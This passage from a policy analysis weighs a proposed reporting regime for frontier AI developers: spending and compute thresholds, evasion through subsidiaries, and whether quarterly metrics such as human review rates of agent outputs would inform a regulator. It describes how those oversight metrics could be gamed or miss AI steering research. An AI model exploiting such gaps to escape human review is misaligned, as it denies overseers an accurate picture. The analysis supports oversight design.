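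The blueprint's threshold still mixes the two approaches, since a company must have trained a large enough model as well as spent enough money. This table applies three possible thresholds to invented laboratories:

| Laboratory | Largest training run (operations) | Yearly spending on training | Yearly spending on all AI research | Covered by a 10^26 threshold alone? | Covered by the blueprint? | Covered by the $1 billion sample rule? |
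|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 10^23 | $2 million | $5 million | No | No | No |
| Start-up | 1.2 × 10^26 | $70 million | $150 million | Yes | No | No |
| Mid-sized developer | 3 × 10^26 | $400 million | $800 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large developer with efficient models | 8 × 10^25 | $600 million | $3 billion | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows a gap in the blueprint. A company that has crossed the computing threshold stays covered while its spending remains high, even if its later models need less computing power. But a new company that started with the more efficient design might never cross it. The blueprint would require the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by their abilities. This could close the gap but would bring back some of the difficulties of judging models.

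Spending is a better measure than revenue for a law about internal use. Most of the duties in California's SB 53 that affect internal use depend on a developer's revenue. A company that raised $3 billion from investors and used its models only for research might have almost no revenue and so escape those duties. Under the blueprint, it would have to report once it had trained a large enough model.

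A company threshold excludes most universities and small firms, even those that use a covered developer's models every day. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a high threshold lets officials focus on the companies that matter most and reduces regulation's tendency to concentrate the market. The blueprint could still cover a publicly funded group of universities that crossed both thresholds. The group's scientists would have a stronger objection than a company would, because they normally publish their work and may have no staff to handle compliance.

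Large companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Three subsidiaries that each spent $80 million on training would each fall below a $100 million threshold, though together they had spent $240 million. Congress could add affiliates' spending together, as SB 53 does with their revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to existing legal tests for companies under common control and expect evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers.

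Reports from the five largest developers would not reveal dangerous abilities that had spread to smaller companies. They would miss, for example, a firm with 20 employees that could automate weapons research using a downloaded model. Extending the reporting duty to every small firm would be a poor remedy, since the most dangerous users would be the least likely to file.

### Whether the regulator would learn enough

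A report that reveals little to competitors may also reveal little to the government. Suppose a developer reports that staff examined 40 per cent of its agents' outputs in one quarter and 10 per cent in the next. The regulator could not tell from these rates whether staff had checked less or the agents had produced more. If total output rose from 10,000 to 40,000, staff examined 4,000 outputs in both quarters, and the number of unexamined outputs grew from 6,000 to 36,000.

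The regulator could also ask for the totals, which would add little commercial risk in a confidential filing. The regulator would then know that human review had not kept up, but not whether any of the 36,000 outputs was dangerous. A developer could also improve its rate by changing what counts as an output. If staff checked one code change in every ten, the rate would be 10 per cent. If the developer instead counted each batch of ten changes as one output, and treated it as examined once someone had checked one change in it, the same work would produce a rate of 100 per cent.

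The share of computing power used autonomously has a different weakness, because it could stay low even if AI were setting the direction of the research. The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, divides the abilities needed for automated AI research into software engineering and "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments are worth trying. Choosing an experiment may take little computing power, while running it may take thousands of chips. A developer could therefore let AI choose every experiment, have people start and supervise each run, and still report a low share.

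Experience with SEC filings suggests another problem, which is that developers might use their reports to promote themselves. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 company filings about AI on Form 8-K, the form for major events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Those filings were public, which gave companies a reason to impress investors. A confidential report to a regulator would remove some of that incentive, and fixed numerical questions would leave less room for promotion than a written account. But a developer that fears an inspection would still have a reason to make its oversight look good.

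Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) does not think disclosure is enough either. In a September letter to Senate leaders, it and other groups argued that the companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. A reporting duty alone would give the regulator no power to intervene if a developer filed accurate reports every quarter while automating its research in a way the regulator considered reckless.

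The reports could still help settle a factual dispute. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest AI abilities have been growing faster since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Comparable figures from every large developer would help officials see whether automation comes before faster progress, and no single company's voluntary disclosures can provide them.

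Officials would need the skill to interpret the figures. The Institute for Progress considers policymakers poorly equipped to measure automated AI research, and recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also favours policies that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves less important than expected. A short quarterly report fits that description better than an approval system.

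A narrow reporting duty is therefore most useful for deciding where to look more closely. If human review fell sharply at one developer, the regulator could use the blueprint's power to examine a filing further and ask for records from the affected research project. Those records might contain training methods, so the objections about trade secrets, takings and security would apply again to that request. The regulator could reduce these concerns by reading the records on the developer's premises and taking away only its conclusions. Without any power to follow up, the regulator would have to wait for the next quarter's percentage.
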